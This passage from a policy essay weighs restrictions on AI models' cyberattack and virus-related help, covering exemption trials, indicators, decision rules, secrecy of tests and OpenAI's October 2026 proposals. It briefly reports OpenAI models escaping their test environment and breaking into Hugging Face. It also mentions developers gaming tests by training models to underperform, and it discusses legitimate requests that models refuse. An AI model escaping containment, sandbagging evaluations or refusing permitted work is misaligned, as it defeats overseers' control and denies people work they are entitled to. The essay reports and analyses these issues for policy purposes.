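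The ministry could then test the exemption with about thirty organisations, including some that struggle with paperwork. The group could include a large bank, a water company, an allied country's response team and the four-person firm that looks after a hospital's network. Each would apply in the normal way and then work through realistic exercises, including one held at night without warning. Two comparison groups of similar organisations would do the same exercises, one with no access and the other with unrestricted access. If teams complete 40% of the exercises with no access, 80% with unrestricted access and 70% under the exemption, the exemption restores three quarters of the value lost without access. The average for the exemption must include organisations that fail to get approval, or the result will overstate how well the exemption works.

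A review after six months would suit this rule, because Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The rule should lapse then unless the minister renews it and publishes the reasons.

Policymakers should relax the rule by one step as soon as an open-weight model does about as well as the hosted one in the hospital test. They should also relax it if hospitals and utilities learn to patch within days, or if the exemption keeps failing the defenders who need it. They should tighten it to a prohibition only with evidence that criminals repeatedly take over vetted accounts, that they do serious damage before the developer can stop them, and that no other model would serve them as well.

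### A biological proposal: limiting help with dangerous viruses

The second proposal would allow only verified institutions to use hosted models for detailed help with growing or altering a dozen named viruses. The attacker in this case is a small group with some laboratory training, which may gain more from a model than a lone novice or a state programme would.

Measuring biological uplift requires a laboratory trial. Trained biologists would work with harmless stand-ins for the viruses, each using the hosted model, an open-weight model or only the internet. The Active Site trial of novices was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate, so this trial would need more people or would have to measure outcomes that occur more often, such as a team finding and correcting its own mistake. It might take most of a year. A narrow provisional rule is reasonable in the meantime,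 because policymakers should not wait for an attack to provide the evidence.

The defensive tasks include developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests, and checking whether DNA screening can recognise disguised orders. Universities, drug companies, public health and veterinary laboratories, and screening firms do this work. Hospital planning and most outbreak detection do not need the restricted help, so the rule should not cover them. Officials should estimate the harm from losing access over ten years as well as over one, since most vaccines take years to develop.

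Before choosing a step, the ministry should check whether controlling materials would work better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Synthetic DNA resembles uranium in this respect more than a downloadable model does, although it is much easier to make than enriched uranium. A country with patchy screening of DNA orders should therefore improve it before acting on models, or at least at the same time. If a substantial danger remains, the choice is similar to the one in the cyber case. Safeguards in every version would block the vaccine teams, so restricted release is better, as long as it covers only the listed viruses.

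The test of the exemption should include an outbreak drill in which 300 scientists who have never applied before ask for access in the same week. The ministry would count how many got a working account within three days. Participants should include a veterinary laboratory with shared rooms and no compliance officer, and a vaccine team in an allied country.

This rule could run for a year before its first review, because the trial takes months and research teams need notice of changes. An outbreak should trigger a review at once. Loosening the rule by one step would be justified if a large trial found little uplift, an equally helpful open-weight model appeared, or DNA screening became nearly universal. A small trial that found no uplift should not be enough, since it might have missed a real effect. If trained people did far better with the model, the ministry should consider banning the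 publication of weights for models with this skill. Vaccine teams could still use the hosted version. A complete prohibition would make sense only if approved users also leaked or misused the model's help and defenders had another way to do their work.

### Indicators to watch

| Field | Indicator | Who can measure it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Open-weight lag in running whole attacks | Government testing institutes | Estimated from very few models |
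| Cyber | Time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack | Cyber agencies, security firms | Falling; varies widely between flaws |
| Cyber | Time to install patches | Cyber agencies, operators | Good figures for British departments, patchy elsewhere |
| Cyber | Defenders' results with and without the restricted model | Agencies, hospitals, software firms | No controlled comparison |
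| Biology | Open-weight lag in practical laboratory help | Institutes with laboratory partners | Written tests only |
| Biology | Trained people's success in controlled trials | Independent trial groups | Not measured in a laboratory |
| Biology | Share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, including orders to benchtop machines | Regulators, suppliers | Coverage incomplete, extent uncertain |
| Biology | Time to approve new users in an outbreak | Health agencies, developers | Not tested |
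| Both | Legitimate requests refused, and hours lost | Developers and their vetted users | Test questions, but no public log of lost work |

Some of these figures can mislead when read alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models trailed leading closed American ones by just over four months. That gap is in general ability, so it does not show when criminals will be able to run whole attacks or when a small group will get reliable advice on growing a virus. The number of refusals can fall because a developer has improved its filters, but also because scientists have given up asking.

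Officials should compare how long it takes to patch a flaw with how quickly attackers exploit it. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine that Estonian officials and security specialists wrote together, reports that the time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. Patching a flaw in eight days is fast by past standards but still too slow for some flaws.

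The table's largest gap is data on defenders' losses. Developers hold the logs of blocked requests, but only users know what each refusal delayed, so a ministry needs information from both. It could collect this through a reporting duty. Governments usually use such duties to learn about dangerous incidents, but the same monthly return could also cover refused vaccine work and delayed intrusion analysis. Companies would have to remove confidential details.

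### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Even with good indicators, officials will have to act while some important numbers are uncertain. The policy they choose can then depend on which of four decision rules they use.

The simplest method is to maximise expected benefit by weighting each possible result by its probability and choosing the policy with the best average. Forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic mostly lay between 0.005% and 1%. Suppose such an epidemic would kill ten million people, a restriction would remove a hundredth of the risk, and the research it delayed would have saved 100 lives a year. The restriction would then save an expected 1,000 lives a year at the high estimate and five at the low one. If one of these two estimates is right, an official using this method should adopt the restriction when the high one has more than about a 10% chance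 of being correct.

An official who guards against the worst case would restrict a powerful AI model even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand. This approach is attractive when a mistake could kill millions. But Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so restricting it has a worst case too. This problem is severe in cyber security. An official who fears an AI-run attack on the power grid would restrict the model, while one who fears that a hostile state already has an equivalent would rush it to every grid operator. They cannot settle the disagreement without asking how likely each case is.

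Winter and Bullock would keep a government's options open by avoiding strict rules for now and spending heavily on its ability to regulate well later. They propose reporting duties, independent testing, whistleblower protection, expert staff and better security against theft of model weights. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. They say such preparation would place very little burden on companies. For example, an earlier US proposal on reporting would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

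That is a strong case for the first two steps of the ladder, but it is less help in deciding whether to go further. The essay appeared in April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By the end of the year models had completed whole attacks in simulated networks, so a sensible if-then rule on cyber might already have come into force. In biology, keeping options open can even favour an early restriction, because a government can lift a limit on a hosted model but can't recall published weights. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a related view of AI development as a whole, calling for "building the brakes" before anyone has proved that society needs to use them.

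In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the moving frontier from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Building the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching last year's best gets much cheaper, so capabilities spread. A government that tried to keep a fixed capability from everyone indefinitely would have to watch more and more people and would succeed less and less. Toner therefore treats the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for building defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had likewise urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

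Toner supports short delays that lengthen the buffer. For cyber security, she suggests training the people who run infrastructure, building new AI abilities into defensive products and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease detection. She offers these as rough ideas rather than expert recommendations.

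| Decision rule | Limit on whole cyberattacks | Limit on help with dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected benefit | Yes, for some months, while many defenders patch slowly | Depends on how likely the higher risk estimates are |
| Guard against the worst case | No clear answer | Yes, even if the high estimates are unlikely |
| Keep options open | Write it early and start it when a model passes the agreed test | The same for hosted models, with more caution about publishing weights |
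| Use the adaptation buffer | Yes, if defenders use the time | A short delay, with most of the effort on screening and response |

For cyber security, officials should decide mainly by expected benefit, because attacks are frequent and they can correct their estimates every few months. For biology, they should give extra weight to the risk of a catastrophe but still count the vaccines a restriction might delay. In both fields, a ministry should also apply Toner's idea by restricting access only when it has a funded plan for using the time gained, and renewing the restriction only if defenders have used that time. A rapid study by the US National Academies, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, supports this for cyber security, finding that restricted access may gain time but that long-term security depends more on resilient systems.

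The buffer may be too short for this. Toner admits that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast, and a hospital can't replace all its old equipment in four to seven months. Under the Estonian doctrine, governments should choose what must not fail and protect it first. In a hospital, that might mean isolating the intensive care unit's machines from the internet this month and leaving the billing system until next year.

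### Who decides, and how much they publish

A testing institute can measure uplift, and cyber and health agencies know what defenders need. None of them should make the final decision, because whoever makes it has to weigh the two kinds of harm and answer for the result. In most countries, an elected minister is the natural choice. The legislature should set limits and renew any long restriction.

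The American arrangement gives more influence to security agencies. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, Executive Order 14409 directs the NSA and CISA to decide, in classified settings, the benchmarks that determine which models the government examines. The NSA understands attackers extremely well, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so its interests differ from those of a software firm that wants to fix every flaw. In July OpenAI favoured federal testing, possibly at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A civilian centre could probably publish its reasoning and bring in health agencies more easily.

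Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want to make federal safety standards and independent testing compulsory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The system would then rely less on companies' goodwill, but if nobody outside government knew what a model had to do to pass, officials could use the test as a hidden veto.

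The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them. Detailed results might show criminals which model to steal and which of its skills to use. In biology, a precise list of dangerous questions could guide an attacker. Secret tests can also draw on intelligence about hostile groups and on unpatched flaws in government systems.

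Secret thresholds, however, leave developers guessing which safeguards they need, and a vaccine team cannot apply early for an exemption from a rule it has never seen. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. This is a real concern because the June order gave Anthropic no reasons, and a California court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected officials to prevent such abuse, including through White House oversight. That offers little protection when the White House is the source of the problem, so courts and independent reviewers matter too.

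To resolve much of this conflict, a government should publish the threshold in words, what happens when a model crosses it, who is exempt, a summary of the evidence and the review date. It can keep the test questions, working exploits and intelligence classified, provided that some reviewers from outside the deciding agency can see them. OpenAI has made its "Critical" level public without giving attackers instructions, but the wording is loose, and a ministry would have to specify what counts as a "well-protected" target.

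Standards also have to be published quickly enough to keep up with the models. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 2026 bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would set up a group of AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for defensive AI. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of setting up the group. It is good that the standards would be public and that operators would help write them, but a year is longer than the estimated time by which open-weight models lag behind the leading models.

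### OpenAI's October proposals

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a plan for cyber defence, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes a "defender's window", the company's term for the head start that defenders have now. Under the plan, governments would require model developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. The plan also calls for getting advanced AI to defenders and dealing with older problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

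OpenAI would profit from some of this. It sells the advanced AI that defenders would use, and its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* makes the same argument about a closing window while promoting OpenAI's products to water companies, local governments and banks. Duties on hosting companies could also raise costs for firms that offer cheap Chinese open-weight models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies like OpenAI lack strong protection from competitors.

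However, the proposals do more than serve OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI admits that its own models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and tougher security rules would cost it money. The evidence for rules on secure testing is good, whoever proposes them. The short lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones, along with the National Academies' findings, also supports the claim that defenders should hurry. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has more than a hundred signatories, but many of them sell security products, so it adds less support than that number suggests.

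A ministry could accept the aim of helping defenders but fund it instead through grants that a water company can spend on any supplier's model or on an engineer to install patches. This would avoid tying the company to OpenAI. Duties on users need particular care because they could burden a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines during an attack, as Hugging Face did.

Governments can also bargain with the leading laboratories, which, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, want protection from competition law so they can cooperate on security. The paper proposes granting it only to laboratories that promise regular open-weight releases after independent risk evaluations. Attackers could use those models too, so the evaluations would have to test them on complete cyberattacks and on helping people work with dangerous viruses. It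 would be safer for a ministry to ask OpenAI and its competitors to report regularly how many legitimate requests their models refuse and how many flaws their vetted users repair.
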